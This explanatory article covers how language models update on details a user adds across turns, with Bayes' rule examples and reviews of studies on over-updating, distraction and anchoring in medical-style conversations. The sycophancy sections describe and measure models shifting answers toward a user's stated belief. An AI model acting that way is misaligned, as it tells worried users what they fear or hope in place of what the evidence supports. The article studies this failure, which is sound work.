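# How details added by the user steer a language model's answers toward rare explanations

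## What is drift toward a rare explanation, and how far should a new detail move an answer?

Drift toward a rare explanation happens when a series of small details moves a language model's answer from a common cause to an uncommon one, although the details together do not justify the move. People usually describe a problem to a chatbot a little at a time. They mention a headache or a noise from the car, read the reply, and then remember something else. The large language model behind the chatbot, which has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives, writes a new answer after each message. Often the new details should change the answer. Most experiments on drift use medical cases, because medicine supplies known diagnoses and known disease frequencies, but the problem can arise wherever evidence comes in pieces.

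In an invented conversation, a user writes that they have had headaches for two weeks, and the model replies that the most likely cause is tension headache. The user adds that the pain is worse in the morning. The model keeps tension headache first and mentions further down that raised pressure in the skull can cause morning pain. The user then says that an aunt had a brain tumour, and the model lists a tumour second. Finally, the user reports dropping a cup yesterday. The model replies that morning headaches, a family history and new clumsiness fit a brain tumour, and lists that explanation first.

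Everything the user said was true, and a doctor would want to hear all of it. But many people have headaches, have relatives with cancer and break dishes, and very few of them have a brain tumour. Whether the last answer is a mistake depends on how common tumours are among people with headaches and on how much each detail raises the chance of one.

### The vocabulary

A *turn* is one message from the user together with the model's reply, so the invented conversation has four turns. Spreading the four facts across these turns is *multi-turn delivery*, while putting them all in a single message would be *single-turn delivery*. Experimenters like to compare the two because the facts stay the same, so a reasoner who weighs only the facts should reach the same answer either way.

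A *hypothesis* is a candidate explanation of what the user describes, such as tension headache or brain tumour. The *differential*, a term from medicine, is the ranked list of hypotheses still under consideration. A hypothesis's *base rate* is how common it is in the relevant population before any details are known. A *rare hypothesis* is one with a low base rate, even if it turns out to be correct for this user.

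A hypothesis's *posterior* is its probability after taking the details into account. *Over-updating* means moving a probability further than the new evidence justifies. *Conditional drift* is the running total of these errors in a model's answer as details accumulate. *Premature commitment* means settling on one hypothesis, common or rare, before the evidence separates it from its rivals. *Framing* is how a user words, selects or interprets the facts. For example, "I dropped a cup" and "I'm losing control of my hand" may frame the same event.

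### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule fixes how far a detail should move a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean that for every person with the rare condition there are 1,000 with the common one. The strength of a detail is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the detail is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is then a multiplication:

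posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast-cancer screening to explain base rates. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, so a positive result is eight times more probable with cancer than without. That result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. Some physicians put it at 80% because they mistake the probability of a positive result given cancer for the probability of cancer given a positive result.

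Suppose a rare explanation starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and the user supplies five details, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. These numbers are illustrative and have no clinical basis. If the details are independent, their ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, which raises the odds to 243 to 1,000, or 0.243. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.243 / 1.243, which is about 20%.

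At that figure, the rare explanation is almost two hundred times more probable than it was at first, so a model should mention it. The common explanation is still four times as likely as the rare one, though, so it should come first. It takes seven such details to make the rare explanation the more likely one.

There are several ways to get this sum badly wrong. One is to start from even odds, as if "tumour or tension headache" were a coin toss. The same five details then give odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%. Another is to start from the right base rate but read each detail as a ratio of 10 when it deserves 3, which gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99%. The two mistakes finish in nearly the same place, but they get there differently:

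| Details so far | Correct | Starting from even odds | Reading each ratio as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 75% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 96.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

A reasoner who forgets the base rate gives a badly wrong probability after the first detail. One who exaggerates the weight of each detail gives probabilities that look reasonable for a turn or two, then goes from 9% to 91% over the next two turns. Researchers can distinguish these errors by asking for a probability after every turn, but not by recording only the final answer.

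The third mistake is to count the same information several times. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the details are independent once the hypothesis is fixed: among people with tension headaches, those who report one detail must be no more likely than the rest to report the next, and the same must hold among people with tumours. Symptoms often fail this condition. Pain on waking, pain that breaks sleep at five and a dull head until ten may be three descriptions of one bad morning. The general form of the rule therefore takes the probability of each new detail given the hypothesis and everything already reported, which is how Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, set up their tests of language models. If five details carry only the information of two, the correct multiplier is 9 and the correct answer is about 0.9%. A reasoner who treats them as five separate clues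 still arrives at 20%, more than twenty times too high, without having misjudged any single detail. (Dependence can also work the other way, when two signs mean little apart and a lot together.)

The base rate is debatable. If the relevant population is people in a neurologist's waiting room, 1 to 1,000 may be far too low. At 1 to 100, the same five details give a probability of 71%. Anyone who claims that a model is drifting therefore needs to say which population its users come from. People who type a worry into a chatbot are a different population from both the general public and a clinic's patients, and their base rates are harder to look up.

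### What the user leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the hypothesis doesn't influence which details the user mentions, but for a worried user it does. Someone whose aunt had a brain tumour may well have read a list of tumour symptoms before opening the chat, and may mention only the symptoms that match it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the difficulty with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, each equally likely at the outset. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on why the speaker picked those flips. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out two cases. If the speaker would have reported flips four, six and nine however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the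 coin favours heads, so the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. Yudkowsky's general rule is to update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this, and never on the content alone.

The same calculation works for symptoms. Suppose the user has read a list of ten, and that each symptom occurs in 60% of people with the tumour and 20% of people with tension headaches. A symptom that is present has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before. A symptom that is absent has a ratio of 40% to 80%, or one half. The user mentions five symptoms. If they would have mentioned any others they had, the remaining five are absent, which cuts the multiplier from 243 to about 7.6. The probability of the tumour is then roughly 0.8%, against 20% for a listener who counted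 only the five matches. With a list of fifteen symptoms and the same five matches, the multiplier falls to about 0.24, so the user's account is evidence against the tumour.

Reading a list of symptoms also changes what people notice. Everyone drops things sometimes, but someone who has just read that clumsiness is a warning sign is more likely to remember doing it. Suppose reading the list raises the share who report a given symptom to 80% among people with tumours and 50% among people with tension headaches. Each report then favours a tumour by a ratio of 1.6 instead of 3, and five such reports bring the probability of a tumour to about 1%.

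These are extreme cases. Silence about a symptom can mean that the user forgot it or never thought it relevant, and then the right figure lies somewhere between 0.8% and 20%. Filtered evidence also still has some value. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes, and a dropped cup is still a small reason for concern. But a listener who doesn't consider the filter will err in a consistent direction, and people often don't consider it. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a substantial fraction of participants formed their beliefs from the information in front of them and ignored how it had been selected. The problem is harder for a language model, because the user's messages may be all it has to go on.

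### What a predictable drift shows

Nobody can check the likelihood ratio of every remark in a real conversation, but Bayes' rule has a consequence that can be tested without knowing any of these ratios. Before a reasoner learns a new fact, its current probability must equal the average of the posteriors it might reach, weighted by how probable each is. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, so this is the *martingale property* of rational belief.

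The proof takes one line, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives it. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the detail that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the present belief and the right side is the average future belief. About one user in five has the symptom from the last example, and for them the probability of the rare explanation rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. For the other four in five, it falls to 0.05%. The weighted average is 0.06% plus 0.04%, which is 0.1% again.

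A rational reasoner cannot expect, on average, to end up more convinced, because if it did, it should be more convinced already. People often state this property loosely, as the rule that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next revision, but sometimes it can. In the example, the next step will probably go down, because most people lack the symptom, but the rare step up is larger, and the two cancel on average.

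So if a model's probability for rare explanations rises on average over the course of conversations with a fair sample of users, the model is departing from Bayes' rule somewhere. The property also limits how often a rational belief can move far. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian who starts at 5% can reach 100% only 5% of the time. By the same logic, a belief that starts at 0.1% can reach 20% in at most about one conversation in 200. A model that reached 20% in one of every ten conversations about headaches would be overshooting, whatever those users had said.

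Augenblick and Rabin measure this by comparing two quantities. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time, and *uncertainty* as the probability multiplied by one minus itself. For example, the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is a head, the belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is a tail, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed. For a Bayesian, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty in expectation, whatever the kind of evidence. Among more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted.

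It follows from their algebra that excess movement in a single step is equivalent to a tendency to move back toward 50%. A rare hypothesis starts far below 50%, so a reasoner who moves too much also drifts upward on average. This can happen even if the reasoner exaggerates evidence for and against the tumour equally. In the running example, suppose a reasoner treats the ratio of 3 as 10 and inflates the opposing evidence in the same proportion. After one symptom is checked, its average belief in the tumour, across cases where the symptom is present and cases where it is absent, rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

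Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting base rates and overreacting to evidence both produce too much movement, so the test does not distinguish between them. They differ in that neglecting base rates leaves a person less certain than a Bayesian would be, while overreacting leaves them more certain. The result also depends on which cases are sampled. When patients really do have the tumour, a perfectly rational reasoner will move toward that diagnosis as evidence comes in. An experiment will therefore show upward drift even in a faultless reasoner if all its cases end in a rare disease, or if its scripted users only add details that match one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, have built a test of language models on the same property, but to detect the opposite failing, in which a belief reinforces itself.

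### How people revise their beliefs

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists tested whether people revise their beliefs too much or too little, and they first found that people revise too little. In a classic set-up, an experimenter draws poker chips one at a time from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and after each draw the participant estimates the probability that the chips come from a given bag. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which estimates usually moved less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to revise as much as they should after one. He attributed most of this shortfall to errors in combining the evidence from several chips, since people understood fairly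 well what each chip meant by itself.

Five years later, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported what looked like the reverse in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and judged how probable it was that each man was an engineer. Each description has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so only the stated numbers should make their odds differ, and the second group's odds should be 5.44 times the first's. If a description leaves the first group at 50%, it should leave the second at about 84%. The two groups' answers averaged 50% and 55%.

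One of the descriptions, of a well-liked and able man called Dick, was written to contain no clue to his profession. Both groups gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random with no description, the same people gave the correct 30% and 70%. An uninformative description was enough to make them ignore the base rate. Moving from 30% or 70% to 50% is a moderate error, but the same mistake would take a hypothesis that starts at 1 to 1,000 all the way to even odds, the case shown in the even-odds column of the table above.

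Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people predict whichever outcome the evidence most resembles, a habit they named *representativeness*. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Their rankings almost matched another group's ratings of how *similar* Tom was to the typical student in each field (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students. The students relied on the sketch even though they did not trust the kind of personality test it was based on. Representativeness leads people to predict rare events whenever the evidence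 resembles them, as morning headaches and a dropped cup resemble the signs of a brain tumour.

Both findings can be right. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people underweight both the new evidence and the base rate. These errors do not cancel. Suppose a reasoner raises the prior odds to the power 0.6 and each likelihood ratio to the power 0.8 (invented exponents), where 1 would be correct for both. Odds of 1 to 1,000 then count as about 1 to 63, and the five details multiply them by 81 instead of 243. The reasoner underreacts to every detail but still arrives at 56%, almost three times the correct answer of about 20%. When the base rate is very low, underweighting it can raise the answer more than underweighting the evidence lowers it.

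Phillips and Edwards found that people fell less far short of Bayes' rule when each observation was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people update more than Bayes' rule warrants on weak signals and less than it warrants on strong ones, in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. Small details in a chat are weak signals. Researchers still dispute how general base-rate neglect is, and Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes challenges to its universality going back to 1996. None of these experiments involved a language model, so we can use them to decide which errors to look for, but not to conclude which ones a model makes.

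### Justified movement, and three causes of the rest

Some movement toward a rare explanation is therefore correct. In the worked example, five independent details should raise the model's estimate from 0.1% to about 20%, and the model should say so while keeping the common explanation first. A model can also recommend a doctor's appointment without drifting, since even a 1% chance of a tumour may be reason enough to go when missing one is so dangerous. It drifts if it tells the user that the tumour is the likely cause.

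An answer can move further than the details justify for at least three reasons, which look alike from the outside. The first is *overweighted evidence*, where the model exaggerates what the details show, counts one fact several times, or neglects the base rate. This error should appear even when the details come from a stranger's case notes and nobody in the conversation has a view on the answer.

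*Sycophancy* is a shift toward the user's view because the user holds it. By the third turn of the invented conversation, the user's fear is plain, and a model that tends to agree with people could switch its explanation to the tumour for that reason alone. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the symptoms fixed and changing what the user appears to believe. The comparison needs care because people sometimes know that something is wrong before they can say what, so a user's opinion can itself be weak evidence.

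*Anchoring* occurs when an earlier answer or number influences a later judgment more than it should. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described it as a habit of starting from whatever value is at hand and adjusting from there. A language model reads its own earlier replies along with the user's new message, so it always has such a value at hand. In the invented conversation, the first reply would have pulled later ones toward tension headache and slowed the drift. Once a later reply had moved the tumour up the list, anchoring would have favoured the tumour instead. Experimenters can look for anchoring by changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

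The causes can also offset one another. A model might exaggerate every detail but stay too close to its first answer, and so finish at 20% by luck. It would look well calibrated until someone gave it the same five details in a single message.

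## Do models move too far on each new piece of evidence?

To show that a model moved too far, an experimenter has to know how far it should have moved. The experimenter can calculate this for a run of coin flips, but not for a detail like a dropped cup, whose likelihood ratio is unknown. The most exact measurements therefore come from artificial games, and the correct answer is less certain in experiments that look more like real conversations.

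### Games with an exact answer

Samanta and colleagues told language models that a coin had an unknown bias, showed them its flips one at a time, and asked for a prediction of the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads as

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

The correct estimate is 4/6, or 67%, after three heads in four flips, and 76/102, or 74.5%, after 75 heads in 100 flips. The coins in the experiment landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, so over 100 flips the correct estimate settles well away from 0% and 100%.

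A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the experimenters used those probabilities instead of asking the models for a number. They told each model to reply with only A for heads or B for tails, and recorded the probabilities of the two letters. Models tend to favour one letter whatever it stands for, so the experimenters posed each question twice, with the meanings swapped, and averaged the results. If a model puts 80% on heads when heads is A and 60% when heads is B, its estimate is 70%.

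The tests covered seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved toward 0% or 100% when the formula gave a result far from both. All seven models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024, so this pattern may not hold for current models.

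A more charitable explanation is that the overshoot reflects how a model chooses its answer. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction is heads every time. A model that puts 99% on the letter for heads may be choosing its best answer. The 99% would then measure how firmly it chooses, which can differ from its estimate of how often the coin lands heads. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not read an internal belief directly, and they compare the overshoot with earlier findings that the later stages of training make models overconfident. For someone asking about a headache, the distinction may not matter much, because a chatbot that names the most likely cause is also choosing an answer.

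Another of their tasks required two steps. Models saw up to 50 film ratings from an unknown viewer, with labels in place of titles, and the average ratings given by four types of viewer. They had to identify the viewer's type and predict a rating for one more film. Larger models identified the type better, although they still put less probability on the true type than Bayes' rule would. But this did not make their rating predictions more Bayesian. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the Bayesian answer and 100 is no overlap, the largest Llama model scored 45 on the viewer's type, against 61 for the smallest. On the rating it scored 53, against 28 for the smallest. (The Bayesian calculation used fuller data than the models had, so some gap was inevitable.)

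The medical task had labels but no exact reference. Samanta and colleagues split 100 cases into five to eight symptom reports each and asked models to classify each case as emergency, urgent, observation or routine. When a simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, the models rated between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Small models also moved observation cases up to urgent, while larger ones moved them down to routine. Missing an emergency is worse than a wasted trip, which may justify overestimating urgency but can't explain why the larger models moved observation cases down.

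Newer models that reason before answering can do this kind of calculation well when given the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins, with a stated prior for each class of protein and set probabilities for each experimental result. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. In a conversation about headaches, though, nobody supplies the base rate or the likelihood ratios, and a model that misjudges the ratios can arrive at far too high a probability even if it multiplies correctly.

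### One sentence at a time

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much weight current models give to an ordinary sentence, using short everyday situations taken from image captions. Each situation came with a statement that might be true and two extra sentences, one that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely. The models gave the statement's probability without any extra sentence and then, in separate conversations, with each one. They had no earlier answer to stick to and no user's opinion to agree with, so the weight of the evidence is the main explanation left for any change in probability.

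Across 15 combinations of model and settings, one sentence moved the stated probability by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. The average for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 25 points. Jhang doesn't say whether these shifts are too large, because the dataset records only which way each sentence should move the probability.

A 25-point rise takes much stronger evidence when the starting probability is low. Going from 50% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 3, but going from 1% to 26% takes about 35, and going from 0.1% to 25.1% takes more than 300. If a model moved by a similar number of points wherever it started, its answers would be reasonable for even chances but far too high for something as rare as a brain tumour. Jhang's averages do not separate out the statements that started out very improbable, so they cannot show whether models make this error.

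Jhang also changed how the extra sentence was introduced, from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". Hearsay should get less weight, and the models' answers did move less in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 2 to 9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points. The second wording also made more answers move the wrong way (11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, up from 9.2%). This increase is hard to justify as caution, because doubt about a speaker should normally shrink the effect of a remark without reversing it.

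The discount was also uneven. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of sentence moved the probability when it came as fact, and how much of that movement disappeared when it came as hearsay:

| Model | Supporting sentence, as fact | Lost as hearsay | Opposing sentence, as fact | Lost as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | 10% | −24.7 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | 6% | −18.6 | 25% |
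| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low effort) | +26.9 | 5% | −26.4 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | 11% | −28.7 | 18% |

In all four rows, hearsay in favour of the statement kept most of its effect, while hearsay against it lost more. Almost everything a chatbot learns from a user is hearsay in this sense. If the same imbalance held for diagnoses, the probability a model gives to any hypothesis under discussion would tend to rise as the user made remarks for and against it. That is a conjecture. Jhang noticed differences of this kind only after seeing the results and did not test them separately, and two of the smaller models showed the opposite pattern.

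### Misleading findings

A more direct test is to plant evidence for a wrong answer and see whether it still affects the model after that answer has been proven wrong. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, did this with published medical case reports. They divided each report into an average of about 26 individual findings and gave a model ten candidate diagnoses. After each finding, the model could wait for the next one or give a final diagnosis. Three other AI models had marked the decisive finding, the first point at which the evidence ruled out every candidate but the correct one.

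In 318 of these cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that favoured one wrong diagnosis. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each finding, matched in type and format. In one case, a man was slowly losing hearing in one ear because of a ball of fungus behind the eardrum. The misleading finding was an eardrum test that suggested trapped fluid. The next finding, fungal threads seen under the microscope, established the correct diagnosis.

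When the misleading finding came early in the case, the strong version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than the weak version, depending on the model. Stronger evidence should move a belief further. But after the models had seen everything, including the decisive finding, belief in the wrong diagnosis was still 4 to 12.5 points higher with the strong version, when it should have been close to zero with either. These measurements came from conversations where the model had not yet offered a diagnosis, so it had no earlier answer to defend. Even when the misleading finding arrived after the decisive one, the strong version reduced, by 4 to 18 points, how often the correct diagnosis ranked first.

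When the models chose when to answer, an early strong finding lowered final accuracy compared with a weak one. The largest drop was 26.7 points, for Qwen3.6-27B, and the drop was only one point for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answered too early with either version. A diagnosis ended the case, so a model that overshot early could give its final answer before later findings corrected it.

The order of the findings had a similar effect. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases. But among runs that reached the decisive finding in both orders, the models' probabilities at that point were nearly the same. A model that overshoots can therefore recover in one order but commit to an answer before recovering in another.

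Reasoning made this worse. With their reasoning mode on, the seven models tested answered before the decisive finding in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered too early in 97% of cases, up from 25% without reasoning, and its accuracy among the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Reasoning helped in the protein experiments, but that task required the model to combine probabilities it already had. In the diagnostic cases, it had to decide what each finding meant and whether it knew enough to stop, and longer reasoning can lead a model to argue confidently for a wrong diagnosis.

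### Irrelevant details

An irrelevant detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the model's probabilities unchanged, and any consistent shift is an error. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added a remark containing a medical term from one of the wrong answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some remarks used the term in a non-medical sense, such as saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer, while others described someone else's health.

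In one question, a man was found on the floor smelling of alcohol, with slurred speech and an unsteady walk. The added sentence said that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of her low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy and diagnosed low blood sugar. Across the models tested, such remarks about other people lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, and non-medical uses of medical words lowered it by 2.2% to 17.8%. Models that scored higher on the original questions lost less accuracy, and the most robust were reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

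Exam questions are an unusual place to test this, because examiners normally include details for a reason. In another example, a patient jokes that a novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o's reply calls the joke a "hint provided in the question". That is a reasonable suspicion in an exam. As with filtered evidence, how much a detail should count depends on why somebody included it. A chatbot user who mentions an aunt's friend may also have a reason, though usually a weaker one than an examiner's.

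In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) added irrelevant details to case descriptions that came without answer options, so the details could not hint at one. They were the kind of details patients volunteer, such as a collection of vintage teacups, a faith in apple cider vinegar, or a pain like stepping on a Lego brick. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its diagnosis in 40% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because both models gave equivalent diagnoses every time when Subedi only reworded or repeated the cases. But the test used only ten cases and ran each once, so GPT-4o's 30% is three cases, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The prompt also demanded a single diagnosis, so a small shift between two close candidates would have looked like a complete change of diagnosis.

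More recent open models also have this problem. *EXCISE* (2026) describes a medical test in which each irrelevant sentence points to a particular wrong option. Nine open models, including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy. A model could label the sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue.

At the same point in a case, Feng and colleagues either repeated an earlier finding or inserted a remark such as "The weather is sunny today." Neither addition carries new information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. This figure includes any difference, whichever diagnosis it favoured, so it does not establish that models count a repeated fact twice. Some of the difference is probably instability. In another check, reassigning the letters that stood for the ten diagnoses changed the final outcome in 10% to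 29% of cases.

### Evidence that models move too little

Models don't overshoot in every experiment. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models with human forecasters on questions about future events, before and after a piece of news. The models often revised in the right direction but by too little, and occasionally moved the wrong way. Jhang points out that the main results measure squared error and agreement on direction, and do not directly compare the size of the revisions. Human forecasters may also be a poor standard, since the individual forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's study moved too much themselves, although a crowd's average may be steadier.

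*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news articles improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and to the latest item. A model can therefore overreact to rumours even if it is slow to react to reliable reports.

The strength of the earlier evidence matters too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in simulated trials came close to Bayes' rule by default, with one regular exception. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply, although it should have risen slightly if the weak evidence also pointed to guilt. A reasoner would make this mistake by averaging the strength of the evidence instead of accumulating it, as Bayes' rule does. In a medical conversation, such a reasoner might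 become less sure of a diagnosis after hearing one more mild symptom of it.

Models can also update less as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models' beliefs during games with hidden information and found that their updates became smaller and less Bayesian as play went on.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tried to determine which of the two errors models make when searching for a better protein or catalyst. They noted that in earlier studies, models with rich background knowledge and no new data clung to their beliefs, as He and colleagues found, while models with no useful knowledge and only weak signals overreacted. A protein or catalyst search involves both rich knowledge and a few noisy results, so models could make either error.

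Akke and colleagues gave five frontier models a series of such searches. They estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and, separately, from the experiments it chose, and then applied the comparison between movement and uncertainty described earlier. They first had to correct the comparison, because noise in the estimates alone can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact. If a model's belief never changes but each reading of it is randomly 5 percentage points too high or too low, the average squared change between successive readings is 0.005. Over ten steps this adds up to 0.05, more than the entire uncertainty of a hypothesis at 5%.

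After the correction, the models still updated too far on new data at every step, whether they were given the full chemical names or only meaningless labels. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, and later revisions were closer to correct. Akke and colleagues take this to mean that the first data overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs. That looks more like neglecting the base rate than exaggerating the evidence, because exaggeration would have kept adding to the error.

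### How the question changes the measurement

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they obtained a probability. Jhang asked the same models either for one number or for five estimates with weights, and averaged the five. Asking for five estimates instead of one number reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) from 42% to 5% for the small open model OLMo-2, and reduced its average movement from 20 points to about 6. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less, with extreme answers falling from 25% to 14% and average movement from 25 to 23 points. A researcher could therefore conclude that OLMo-2 moves a lot or a little depending on how the last line of the prompt asks for the probability.

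The order of the questions matters too. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They asked how likely that person was to be the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100% in all 210 sessions where it had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. When it gave those estimates last, its median answer was 95%. The models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so a model that has already given that estimate must answer 100% to be consistent with it.

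How the evidence is delivered also affects the model's estimates. Samanta and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen model the same coin flips in batches of different sizes. Its average error was 26 points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all 100 together. Some of what looks like misjudged evidence is therefore difficulty with a long run of very short messages. The gap between formats shrank in larger models, and it did not appear when each message carried a complete item. The model's earlier replies can also matter. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) found, using intensive-care records, that estimates of a patient's risk averaged 9.5 points higher when the model had access to its previous assessment.

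Models overshoot most clearly when a detail is weak or irrelevant but resembles one of the candidate answers, and when they must pick a single answer. They are more likely to undershoot when they get strong evidence on a question they have already forecast, or late in a long interaction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found a similar pattern in people. Someone describing headaches to a chatbot mostly supplies weak evidence and wants to know the most likely cause, so overshooting is the greater risk.

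## How much of the shift is agreement with the user?

Suppose the user in the headache conversation says "I think it's a brain tumour", and the model's estimate for a tumour rises from 20% to 30%. The model may simply be agreeing, but the opinion may also be weak evidence. If people with tumours are about 1.7 times as likely to say this as people with tension headaches, Bayes' rule gives exactly this rise. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't establish sycophancy. An experimenter also has to work out how strongly the opinion supports a tumour, and whether the model's estimate rose by more than that evidence justifies.

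### Separating deference from evidence

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) puts the same question to a model in three versions. In one task, the first version has the model read part of a negotiation and estimate the chance that it ends in a deal, given that both speakers are willing to compromise. The second adds that a stranger, Emma, believes there will be a deal because both speakers are willing to compromise. The third replaces "Emma believes" with "I believe". As evidence, Emma's opinion should count about as much as the user's, so any extra shift in the estimate when the opinion is the user's is a response to who holds it.

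Atwell and colleagues measure that extra movement in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

user-specific shift = log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(Emma) / (1 − p(Emma))]

Here p(user) is the model's probability when the user holds the opinion, and p(Emma) is its probability when Emma holds it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% with no opinion, 70% with Emma's and 95% with the user's. Emma's opinion multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Changing "Emma" to "I" raises the log-odds from 0.85 to 2.94. This shift of 2.10 multiplies the odds by about 8, the same effect that a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 8 would have.

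Real shifts were usually smaller. For GPT-4o-mini, the total shift was 0.398, of which 0.323 also appeared with the stranger's opinion and only 0.075 was specific to the user. Starting from 50%, that means about 58% with the stranger's opinion and 60% with the user's. Comparing only "no opinion" with "user's opinion" would have counted all ten points as sycophancy, although about four-fifths of the shift was not specific to the user. The split varied a lot between models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, almost the whole shift of 1.161 was specific to the user.

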